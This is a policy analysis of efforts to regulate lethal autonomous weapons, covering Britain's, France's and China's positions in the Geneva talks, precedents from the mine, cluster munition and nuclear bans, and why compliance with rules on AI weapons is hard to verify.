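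A fair test would compare how many civilians are harmed when autonomous weapons and human operators attack similar targets in similar surroundings. Armies would have to record the attacks and let outsiders see the results. The Senate committee's bill would create a repository of failures and near misses, which could supply part of the data. But in its budget request the same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting by two-thirds the office that independently tests weapons, according to Liang. Without such data, the claim is a reasonable hypothesis, and a government that relies on it has reason to fund the tests.

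### The security argument

Both governments' positions rest on the argument that a state that keeps a rule may lose a war if its rival can secretly break it, though neither government sets this out formally in its statements. The table gives illustrative values for one state, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The rival faces the same choices.

| | Rival keeps the rule | Rival secretly breaks the rule |
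|---|---|---|
| State keeps the rule | 3 | 0 |
| State breaks the rule | 4 | 1 |

The state does better by breaking the rule whether its rival keeps it (4 rather than 3) or breaks it (1 rather than 0). The same is true for the rival, so both break the rule and receive 1 each, although each would have received 3 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. This result holds only under certain assumptions.

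One is that cheating brings a large and lasting advantage. Hegseth evidently believes that cheap autonomous weapons could bring such an advantage. He named the project to build the new command after Agincourt, where English longbows defeated a larger French army in 1415. Vincent points out that France went on to win the war. Rivals can copy drones and develop defences against them, so any advantage they bring may be brief.

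Another assumption, that the rival can hide what it is doing, is quite realistic for autonomous weapons. According to Just Security, some weapons can already operate without an operator and need one's approval to attack only because their users have chosen to require it. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but in practice an operator makes the final decision to attack. An army could drop that requirement without changing the drone's appearance. Better detection could change the payoffs, but only if it revealed more than the hardware.

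The ease of switching also helps the state that kept the rule. If it owns similar drones and has tested the software, it could respond to cheating within weeks, and its outcome would be better than the 0 in the table, perhaps close to 1. A treaty that restricted use but allowed research would preserve this option, though it would leave both sides closer to breaking the rule.

The argument also assumes that a state gains by being the only one to cheat, but it might not if the weapons caused accidents, started an unwanted war or spread to armed groups. Suppose these dangers reduce the 4 in the table to 2. If *q* is the probability that the rival keeps the rule, keeping it is worth 3*q* on average and breaking it is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Keeping the rule is then better whenever *q* is more than one half, so each state needs only to think that the other is more likely to keep the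 rule than to break it.

Finally, the table assumes that both sides would prefer mutual restraint to an arms race, but a government that expected to win the race would not. President Trump's talk of "global dominance" in AI, which Klare links to the American votes of 2025, fits a government that expects to win better than one that competes reluctantly. Russia may not prefer mutual restraint either. According to Ukrainian intelligence, in February 2025 it began using the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator. A state that finds such weapons useful in a war has reasons to keep them whether or not its rivals cheat, and perfect detection of cheating would not remove those reasons.

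## Positions in between: Britain, France and China

Russia and the United States will probably resist a binding protocol throughout drafting in 2027 and 2028. Britain, France and China are harder to predict, because they have neither led the call for a treaty nor rejected new rules outright. France is closest to the states that want a treaty, and Britain has stayed closer to the United States. China says it wants to ban a kind of weapon that hardly any army would build.

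### France

In 2017 France and Germany proposed that states begin with a political declaration. By November 2025 France was one of 44 states backing a paper in favour of negotiating from the Geneva draft. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland submitted the paper on behalf of the 44. Seventeen of these states are NATO members, so a NATO government could join them without breaking with its allies.

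France also supports the two-tier approach. At the preparatory meeting of September 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, its delegate welcomed the expert group's report for combining prohibitions with regulations. He then listed what the experts still had to work out: legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters, technical standards for testing, and accountability in practice. The limit on changing parameters is important because a commander's order confining a drone to one valley for an hour does little if the drone's software can extend the area or the time.

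French delegates have wanted the rules to cover many weapons. In September 2025 the expert group argued over whether the definition should cover only weapons that "identify" a target, a requirement some feared would exclude many systems. Varella reports that France compared the effort to define "identify" to an earlier failed attempt to define "lethality", and wanted the definition to "remain wide reaching".

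France has been less definite about the result. It told the September meeting that the next mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations of a future instrument", but that it would work towards any mandate that could win consensus. A day earlier, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), the French ambassador had asked only for a mandate "to discuss a future instrument". Both quotations are interpreters' words from an automatic transcript, so the change from "discuss" to "negotiations" may mean nothing. France did not say on either day that the instrument should be binding.

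### Britain

Britain has voted for the General Assembly's texts on autonomous weapons but did not join the 44 states' statement. In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, the British campaign group Article 36 criticized Britain for staying out of an earlier version even though it repeatedly calls the CCW its preferred forum. In a working paper that November, the United Kingdom (2025) called the expert group's discussions "constructive and detailed".

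That month a member of parliament asked whether the government supported treaty negotiations in 2027. Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, answered that the CCW was the appropriate forum because it was inclusive, expert and "consensus based". In September 2026 Britain again asked for a mandate with "broad support" that would preserve the consensus reached that month.

A government could make these procedural statements whether it hoped for a treaty or hoped to avoid one. The draft articles that Britain submitted with the United States and five other countries deal more with substance. They also contain prohibitions and regulatory measures, but derive both from existing humanitarian law. Britain therefore accepts the two-tier structure, but its version of the first tier would mostly restate what is already illegal.

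### Whether they resisted being bound

Press accounts of the November 2026 conference disagree about Britain and France. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian, lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that "resisted being bound by a new law" and preferred a non-binding agreement. It also reports that European and NATO states expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. JURIST names only the United States and Russia as military powers that opposed a treaty mandate.

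The accounts may be compatible, since a government can prefer voluntary rules and still be willing to accept a protocol if everyone else does. But "resisted" is stronger than anything France said in September, when it raised the possibility of negotiations itself. The word is more plausible for Britain, which had avoided endorsing negotiations for at least a year. Neither government, however, had promised to accept a binding result. Judging by their own statements, France seems to have been ready to negotiate first and decide later whether the result would be binding, and Britain seems to have been willing to go along with this if the major powers did. The mandate that the parties adopted, with both countries' consent, also leaves that decision for later.

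### Settling the content before the legal force

The main argument for this order of work is that governments may discover they agree. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) argues that a "ban or bust" debate can hide how much states have in common. The expert group's experience partly supports this, since even Russia and the United States accepted the group's elements in September 2026 while the legal form was still open.

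Whether a government accepts a rule often depends on whether the rule will be legally binding. If the draft limited an autonomous weapon to one hour of operation, an army might welcome the limit as guidance, which a commander could ignore in an emergency, but reject it as law. If states agreed on the one-hour limit before deciding whether it would be binding, some of them would have accepted it only as guidance.

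While the form is left open, a government that fears the text may become binding also has a reason to weaken its content. Brazil complained in September 2026 that the final report had diluted the earlier language on prohibitions and no longer recognized the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Supporters of a treaty could therefore accept weaker language to win a binding text and end up with that language in voluntary guidelines.

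Switzerland has suggested a way around part of this problem. It wants a binding instrument but told the September meeting that it was open to combining legally and politically binding elements. Negotiators could then make the prohibitions law and leave, for example, testing standards as guidance. They would have to decide whether each provision was legally binding as they wrote it, so governments would know what they were accepting.

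### China's five features

China has endorsed a legally binding instrument for longer than France has been ready to negotiate one. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online post that quotes a journal article, describes how in 2018 China repeated this endorsement and also proposed a narrow definition of the weapons. It restated the definition in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones that states should prohibit and "acceptable" ones that they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

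- **Lethality:** it carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- **Full autonomy:** no person intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- **No means of termination:** once it has started, nobody can stop it.
- **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- **Self-evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

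China proposed prohibiting weapons with "all of the five characteristics" through an agreement modelled on the protocol on blinding lasers.

A loitering munition shows how little this would prohibit. Suppose an officer sends one of these circling drones to search ten square kilometres for enemy radars. The drone selects a radar and dives on it without human approval, but the officer can call it back by radio until the last seconds. The table compares this drone with two more dangerous versions.

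| Feature | With a recall command | Without a recall command | Without recall, and still learning after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full autonomy | No, the officer can intervene | Yes | Yes |
| No means of termination | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indiscriminate effect | No, it looks for radars | No | No |
| Self-evolution | No | No | Yes, if it goes beyond what people expected |
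| Features present | 1 | 3 | 4 |

China's ban would not cover even the last version. To be prohibited, it would also have to attack regardless of the target. Such a weapon would endanger the army that launched it, and existing law already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so the ban would add almost nothing to the law.

All three versions would count as lethal autonomous weapons under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, because each identifies, selects and engages a target without human intervention. That definition determines what states would have to regulate, so it is fairer to compare China's list with the draft's prohibitions. The draft would prohibit any weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, whatever its other features. A drone that attacked anything that moved would therefore be illegal under the draft even if it could be recalled, although it would lack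 at least one of the five features on China's list.

*Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), by Gerald Mako for the Lieber Institute, concludes that China would allow autonomy in any weapon that lacks at least one of the five features, given "appropriate" human involvement. That conclusion is right about the ban, but the 2022 paper is stricter about the weapons it calls acceptable. They must always be under human control, comply with humanitarian law, and allow people to suspend them "at any time". The drone without a recall command does not meet that standard, so it is neither unacceptable nor acceptable. Even the drone with a recall command would no longer meet the standard once the enemy jammed its radio.

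China would let countries "decide on their own specific measures" for acceptable weapons, so in practice each army would judge whether its own drones could be suspended reliably enough. China has not proposed prohibiting every weapon that is not acceptable, a ban that would make its position one of the strictest in Geneva.

### What China has done since

China has spoken more favourably of regulation than its abstentions in the General Assembly and its absence from the 2026 REAIM text suggest. In October 2024 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that weapons using AI should remain under human control. A year later, according to Mako, China told the Assembly's First Committee that it supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", meaning after states had agreed on a working definition and the scope of regulation.

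In September 2026 China told the preparatory meeting that it favoured new rules for emerging technologies. It wanted the Review Conference to reach a "mutually acceptable mandate" through "consensus-based negotiations". Negotiating a mandate is a much smaller commitment than negotiating a treaty. Bot Mutiny lists China among the states that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol at the conference. Willingness would fit what China had said before, but active support would be a change, since it would mean that China thought the conditions were now mature or had stopped insisting on them.

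### Why China takes this position

China may simply be cautious about definitions, a subject it has raised consistently for a decade. *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* to the Fifth Review Conference in 2016 called the definition and scope of these weapons "the precondition and basis" for discussing anything else. In 2022 China added that the technology's civilian uses made agreement harder as the discussion widened. Such caution would lead China to abstain on a resolution that pointed towards negotiations before anyone had settled the definition, but it does not explain why China's own definition is so narrow.

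Mako thinks China wants to keep its options open. By supporting a ban in principle, it can appeal to governments that want a treaty without giving up any weapon the People's Liberation Army is likely to want. The legal site Lawfare made a similar point about the 2018 definition, arguing that a ban on such weapons could be symbolic while implicitly legitimizing others. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026), a briefing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, finds that great powers in general avoid restrictions while they compete over strategic technologies. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu and Harjani, 2026) attributes the divisions in the expert group to geopolitical tensions and the interests of defence industries. These pressures apply to all the major powers, so they explain China's reluctance better than its decision to endorse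 a ban when Russia did not.

A preference for UN forums could explain why China did not endorse the 2026 REAIM text. China (2025) called the CCW "the most appropriate forum" for autonomous weapons, and it voted for the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on military AI. But it endorsed the first REAIM document in 2023, so it does not avoid such summits on principle. The preference also cannot explain why China abstained in December 2025, because that vote took place in the General Assembly, a UN body, and the resolution asked the CCW to finish the work.

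China has kept the five features since 2018, although they would leave almost every plausible weapon legal. The best explanation seems to be that it wants to keep its options open. Caution about definitions may still explain some of the abstentions, but China lost part of its reason for waiting when it joined the consensus on a definition in September 2026. It could still justify further delay on the grounds that states have not agreed on the scope of regulation.

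### What would distinguish progress from delay

General support for the expert group is weak evidence of a government's position, because a government can praise the talks for years without accepting any rule. Proposals and choices that would require it to give something up are better evidence.

| Government | Evidence of a step towards a binding rule | Evidence of delay |
|---|---|---|
| France | It submits treaty language on the subjects it listed in September 2026 and says it wants a protocol | It keeps asking for more expert discussion of those subjects without proposing text |
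| Britain | It says publicly that it would accept a binding result, and supports limits that go beyond existing law | It supports only provisions that restate existing law, or answers questions about a treaty by praising the forum |
| China | It agrees to prohibit weapons with only one or two of its five features, or says exactly which conditions must be "mature" | It reopens the definition agreed in September 2026 or insists on all five features |

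The most useful test of China's position would be a proposal to prohibit weapons that people cannot suspend at any time. China has already said that acceptable weapons must meet this standard, so the proposal would only make it binding. China could hardly cite the lack of a definition as a reason to refuse. If it agreed, it would have to give up drones designed to keep attacking after losing contact with their operators, which may be among the autonomous weapons its army most wants.

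## Whether an agreement can work without the largest military powers

Any of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can block the text due in 2028, so some supporters of a treaty want to negotiate one outside the CCW. After the November conference, Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons would now have to do so. *Code and Conflict*, a paper from the German political foundation FES, argues that legal rules on autonomous weapons would protect civilians better even if some states stayed out.

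Sceptics answer that such a treaty would bind only states that do not matter militarily. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, warned in February 2026 that UN negotiations could become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". Since 1997 governments have banned anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons in treaties that China, Russia and the United States have not joined. The record of these bans gives each side some support.

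### Two routes outside the CCW

Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) recommended negotiating either at a conference of willing states or through the UN General Assembly.

Canada began the mine ban by the first route. In October 1996 it invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a treaty that had not yet been written. Norway hosted the negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, did not get them and stayed out. Governments signed the treaty that December, and it took effect on 1 March 1999.

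The nuclear weapons ban came from a conference open to every UN member. The General Assembly voted to hold it in December 2016, by 113 to 35 with 13 abstentions. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part, and it cast the only vote against the treaty.

| Step | Conference of willing states | General Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Convening | One government or a small group invites others, and can require them to accept the aim | The Assembly votes to hold a conference that any member may attend |
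| Adopting the text | Participants set the rules; for mines and cluster munitions, two-thirds could decide | Two-thirds of those voting could decide on the nuclear ban |
| Entry into force | About six months after 40 ratifications (mines) or 30 (cluster munitions) | 90 days after 50 ratifications (nuclear weapons) |
| Whom it binds | Only states that ratify or accede | Only states that ratify or accede |

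A host can keep opponents away from its own conference, but they can attend a General Assembly conference and try to weaken the text. The Assembly route is easier for small states, though, because they already have diplomats in New York.

Supporters have enough votes for either route. In October 2026, 163 states voted in the First Committee to ask the CCW to negotiate on autonomous weapons, though some of them would probably not vote to take the subject elsewhere. The mandate of November 2026 also gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028. By contrast, earlier campaigners on mines and on cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed attempt, according to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'*.

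The rules of such a treaty might become customary law and bind states that never joined, but a state that objects consistently while a custom is forming is generally exempt from it. Any influence on outsiders would have to come from lost customers, damage to their reputation or pressure from allies.

### The mine ban

The table shows who belonged to the three bans in late 2026.

| Ban | Parties | NATO members (of 32) | China | France | Russia | United Kingdom | United States |
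|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | 162 | 26 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cluster munitions (2008) | 112 | 23 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nuclear weapons (2017) | 75 | 0 | No | No | No | No | No |

The mine ban covers mines that a person sets off by stepping on or touching them. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, 2025) reports that by late 2025, 94 parties to the ban had finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. More than 50 countries once made these mines, and Amnesty International USA counted 41 that had stopped. The Monitor still lists twelve producers, all outside the treaty, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively making or developing mines. Human Rights Watch (2024) credited the treaty with a "virtual end" to transfers.

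The conduct of the United States is the best evidence that the Mine Ban Treaty influenced a major power outside it. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that after the treaty the United States used anti-personnel mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, produced no new ones, and spent more than any other country on mine clearance. It also transferred no mines to other countries until 2024, when it supplied them to Ukraine.

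This restraint began before the treaty. American forces had last used the mines on any scale in 1991, and the United States stopped exporting them in 1992. The ban may have helped sustain and extend the policy. In 2014 the Obama administration limited use to the Korean peninsula, according to the Stimson Center's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines*. President Trump lifted that limit in 2020, President Biden restored it in 2022, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its removal again in December 2025. In his memo, Hegseth called the change a "force multiplier", according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. A power outside a treaty can therefore restrain itself for decades, but a new president can still reverse the policy.

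Casualty figures are harder to interpret. Recorded casualties from mines and unexploded ordnance fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about 9 in 2013, but had risen to 19 a day by 2025. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that 6,929 people were killed or hurt in 2025, half of them in Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the treaty. The count also includes casualties from improvised mines laid by armed groups and shells left over from old wars, so it is a poor measure of whether governments that joined have kept the treaty.

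### The cluster munitions ban

Cluster munitions scatter bomblets over a wide area. Many fail to explode and later kill people who pick them up or step on them. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports no confirmed use by any party to the ban since governments adopted it in May 2008.

This record is meaningful because the states that joined included Britain, which had wanted to keep the weapon. Britain had used cluster munitions in Iraq as recently as 2003, and it resisted a full ban until the last days of the negotiations, when Prime Minister Gordon Brown agreed to give up all of its stocks. By the end of 2023, the parties had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, almost 1.5 million munitions.

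Uppsala University (2026), in an article recommending the same route for autonomous weapons, argues that the ban on cluster munitions has imposed "real reputational costs" on users. There is some evidence of this in the United States. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making cluster munitions in 2016 and blamed the difficulty of getting political approval for exports. But concern for its reputation did not stop the United States from supplying cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, after criticizing Russia for using them there in 2022.

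States outside the treaty have since rebuilt part of the trade. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make cluster munitions for the United States. It also reports signs that North Korea had supplied Russia. According to Human Rights Watch, Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, and Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that 927 of them were in Ukraine.

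Ukraine's use of cluster munitions does not violate the treaty banning them, because Ukraine never joined it. Ukraine is a party to the mine ban, but the Monitor has found that it also uses anti-personnel mines. Russia belongs to neither treaty and has used both weapons extensively.

### The nuclear weapons ban

No state with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban, and there is no sign that it has led any of them to dismantle a warhead. Membership has also nearly stopped growing, rising from 74 parties in October 2025 to 75 in December 2026.

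The General Assembly also votes very differently on the two bans. In December 2025, 45 states voted against the annual resolution supporting the nuclear ban, according to the United Nations. Only Russia voted against the one supporting the mine ban, and 19 states abstained. Most governments outside the mine ban evidently did not want to oppose it openly. That included the United States, though Hegseth signed his memo the same month. Nuclear-armed states and their allies are willing to oppose the nuclear ban openly because their defence plans depend on the weapon.

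### The states that left

Five NATO members near Russia have left the mine ban, the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February, according to Brussels Signal (2025). Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions ban on 6 March 2025, the first state to do so, according to *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, 2025).

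Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines to comply with the mine ban, according to ReliefWeb. Finland, Lithuania and Poland now plan to make new ones. Paweł Zalewski, Poland's deputy defence minister, wanted "large quantities as soon as possible" and raised the possibility of exporting some to Ukraine, according to The Independent's *Poland ready to lay mines for ‘East Shield’ amid Russian threat*.

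The withdrawals are the strongest evidence for the sceptics. Arab News' *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines* reports that Zalewski justified Poland's exit partly by pointing out that Russia had never accepted the ban. Russia had not accepted it when Poland joined in 2012 either, so its absence does not explain the decision by itself. Poland left after Russia had invaded a neighbour and laid mines there on a huge scale, which made Poland think it might have to fight Russia itself.

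The five withdrawals from the mine ban treaty do more damage than their number suggests, because a ban on mines matters most in countries that expect an invasion. A government with no enemy at its border gives up very little by remaining a party. The five countries made up about 3 per cent of the treaty's members, and Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed.

Ukraine could not leave the mine ban treaty, which does not let a state withdraw while it is at war. In July 2025 Ukraine announced instead that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty. The other parties rejected this at their December meeting because the treaty has no provision for suspension. Ukraine remained formally bound, but the other parties had no means of stopping it from using mines.

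### How autonomous weapons compare

Campaigners against mines and cluster munitions may have benefited from victims the public could see, weapons that armies could do without, and a limited number of producers.

Mines and cluster bomblets injure people for years after a war, and the remains usually show what caused the injury. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in March 2026 four munitions experts identified American BLU-91/B mines near the Iranian city of Shiraz from photographs alone, and only one party to the war was known to own the system that drops them. The mine ban treaty does not cover these mines, which are anti-tank, but the case shows how outsiders can shame a government without its cooperation. A crashed drone would not usually show whether a person or software chose the target. Autonomous weapons may have just as many victims, but campaigners will struggle to prove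 who they are. Blinding lasers had hardly any victims when governments banned them, so a ban does not need visible victims if armies do not much want the weapon.

Armies want autonomous weapons, whereas most thought they could manage without mines in 1997, when few European governments expected a large land war. That judgement changed in the states nearest Russia after 2022, and five of them left the mine ban treaty. Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* concludes that humanitarian rules become fragile once armies see a weapon as useful and build it into their plans. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face this difficulty from the start, because drones are already central to the war in Ukraine. It would have a better chance if it left armies most of what they want, for example by prohibiting only weapons that seek out and attack people.

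A ban can work even if many countries produce the weapon. More than fifty countries made anti-personnel mines, and the ban ended most production because most of those countries joined it or stopped producing them without joining. Autonomous weapons may have at least as many producers, since a small company can add targeting software to a cheap drone. Of the countries likely to be important suppliers, France and Germany have backed negotiations in Geneva, but the United States, Russia, Israel, China and Türkiye did not even support the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons.

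On this comparison, autonomous weapons as a whole are harder to ban without the largest military powers than mines were. They are probably easier to ban than nuclear weapons, because a state can keep its drones and accept limits on how they choose targets, whereas the nuclear treaty requires its parties to give up the weapon entirely.

### Exporters and American allies

A treaty's influence beyond its parties would show in whether arms exporters outside it changed what they sold. Exports of mines almost ended although the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty banning them. However, the United States and Türkiye, which are outside the treaty on cluster munitions, both disclosed plans in 2026 to send more of those weapons to Ukraine. If a treaty on autonomous weapons took effect and companies in the United States, Israel and Türkiye then stopped offering the prohibited kinds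 to other customers, the sceptics' argument would be much weaker.

Customers could apply some of this pressure. If Germany, Japan and Australia joined, a manufacturer that wanted their orders would have to offer drones that met the treaty's limits. But it might only disable a software function for those customers and leave it on for everyone else. The pressure would be stronger if the treaty also barred parties from buying any model sold elsewhere in a prohibited form, though many defence ministries would resist such a rule.

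The other test is whether American allies would join without the United States. Before the recent exits, every NATO member except the United States belonged to the mine ban, but none has joined the nuclear weapons ban. The treaties' terms explain part of this difference. Article 21 of the cluster munitions ban lets parties fight alongside allies that have not joined, as long as they do not use the weapons themselves, which made that ban much easier for NATO governments to accept. The nuclear ban forbids parties to host another country's nuclear weapons or to encourage anyone to possess them, which is hard to reconcile with relying on American nuclear protection.

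A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably need a clause like Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which lets members take part in military operations with countries that have not joined. If Germany joined and the United States did not, German troops could then serve in an operation where American forces used autonomous drones, but a German commander could not order a strike with those drones. Campaigners would call the clause a loophole, and they would be partly right, but few American allies would join without it.

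Seventeen NATO members have supported negotiating from the Geneva draft, but the United States has a veto in that forum, so they did not have to choose between a treaty and their main ally. An invitation to a conference elsewhere would force them to choose. If France and Germany accepted it and then ratified the resulting treaty, American commanders would have to plan joint operations with them around its limits, even if the United States had not joined. If they declined, the treaty would probably resemble the nuclear ban treaty, with many members and almost no effect on the armies that use the weapons.

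## Whether a rule on AI weapons can be verified at all

Inspecting weapons may not show whether a state is complying with a treaty on autonomous weapons. Suppose an army has two drones with the same camera, computer, warhead and radio. With one, a soldier watches the video and picks the target. The other searches for vehicles and attacks the first that matches its target profile. The drones differ only in their software, or even in a single setting, which a technician can change in minutes. A satellite image would not reveal the difference, and an inspector who took the drones apart would find the same components.

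Watching drones in flight would give only a little evidence of whether they select their own targets. A drone that sends no radio signals might be selecting its own targets, but it might instead be steered by a pilot through a fibre-optic cable, as some drones used by both armies in Ukraine are. A drone that does transmit may still be choosing what to attack and only sending its operator pictures.

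*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts checking AI weapons with older arms control, in which trained experts could check physical measurements against objective standards. Researchers are trying to work out what neural networks have learned, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Even if inspectors could read a drone's software perfectly, they would learn only about the version installed that day.

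### Three earlier treaties

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited things that are easy to count. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 nuclear warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged data twice a year, gave each missile and bomber an identification number, and allowed up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. Both sides also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

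Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia could still count each other's silos and submarines from space, but the rest of the verification system had required both governments to cooperate.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, faces a problem more like that of software. Chlorine purifies water and is also a poison gas, so the convention defines a chemical weapon partly by its intended purpose. Parties declare their stocks and relevant factories, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects them. Parties have declared 97 former weapons factories, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025),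 and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them. A party can also demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another party's territory, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has ever taken place.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared only part of its chemical programme. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) held the Syrian government responsible. Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate that year. In 2018 the convention's parties voted to let the OPCW identify attackers itself, which required only a two-thirds majority. Russia or another of Syria's supporters could have blocked a similar decision under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which requires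 consensus.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. A party that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto action. The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, partly within a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. States later negotiated an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence and commercial secrets.

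| Feature | Used in | Value for autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Counting declared weapons | New START | Low, because the number does not show who selects the targets |
| Identification numbers | New START | Moderate, because investigators could trace a wreck to a unit |
| Covers that protect secrets | New START | Uncertain, because software is harder to cover than a warhead |
| Visits to declared factories | Chemical convention | Low, because an army can install software after delivery |
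| Definition by purpose | Chemical convention | Useful in law, but inspectors still need evidence of the purpose |
| Investigation of alleged use | Chemical convention | Moderate, because attacks leave evidence, though autonomy leaves no residue as sarin does |
| Complaints to the Security Council | Biological convention | Low against a permanent member or its ally |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a more optimistic assessment of factory inspections. It rates inspections of military production as highly feasible within two to four years, with secrecy and a lack of political will as likely large obstacles. But those inspections would look for especially powerful weapons, such as new weapons of mass destruction, so an ordinary drone that becomes autonomous only at the front would pass them.

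### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms control is rare mainly because inspections that could ease fears of cheating would also expose other things a state wants to protect. After the Gulf War, for example, inspectors could not be sure that Iraq had given up its banned weapons without examining the office that concealed them. The same office protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had already placed agents in inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive visits even after it had suspended its weapons programmes.

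The argument can be put as two thresholds. The lower one is the smallest chance of detection that makes cheating not worthwhile. Suppose an army gains 3 if it cheats undetected and loses 2 if it is caught. If *p* is the chance of being caught, the expected gain from cheating is 3(1 − *p*) − 2*p*, or 3 − 5*p*, which reaches zero when *p* is 0.6. Monitoring would have to catch at least 60% of violations. In Coe and Vaynman's fuller model, which covers many periods, this minimum rises if a state can arm quickly or would gain a lot of power by doing so.

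The upper threshold is the most monitoring a state can safely allow. Beyond it, the other side would rather use what it learned to attack or build up its forces than keep the agreement. If the upper threshold is below the lower one, no level of inspection satisfies both sides. The percentages below are invented to show the three possible outcomes.

| Weapon | Chance of detection by own intelligence | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Result |
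|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships in the 1920s | 80% | 50% | Irrelevant | Agreement without inspections |
| Intermediate-range missiles in 1987 | 30% | 60% | 75% | Agreement with limited inspections |
| Autonomous drones, if inspectors must read the software | 10% | 70% | 40% | No agreement |

The first two outcomes match the history. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could reveal any serious cheating. Britain accepted limits on battleships but resisted inspections of its other forces, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks were. In the missile talks of the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere" and then realized it could not accept them at its own factories. Negotiators settled on narrower access and a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing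 the design of permitted ones.

Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about inspections after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. This fits Jane Vaynman's argument in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as summarized by New Books Network, that changes of leadership can make arms control possible.

For drones, the evidence of compliance and the military secrets are largely in the same files. An inspector who could read the targeting software would learn what the drone looks for and what it misses, and an enemy could use that information to disguise its vehicles. An equivalent of the missile sensor would have to confirm which software a drone was running without revealing how it worked. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could ease the problem by reporting only whether a state complies. After Iraq, though, many governments would doubt that the inspectors were neutral.

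### Drones in the "dead zone"

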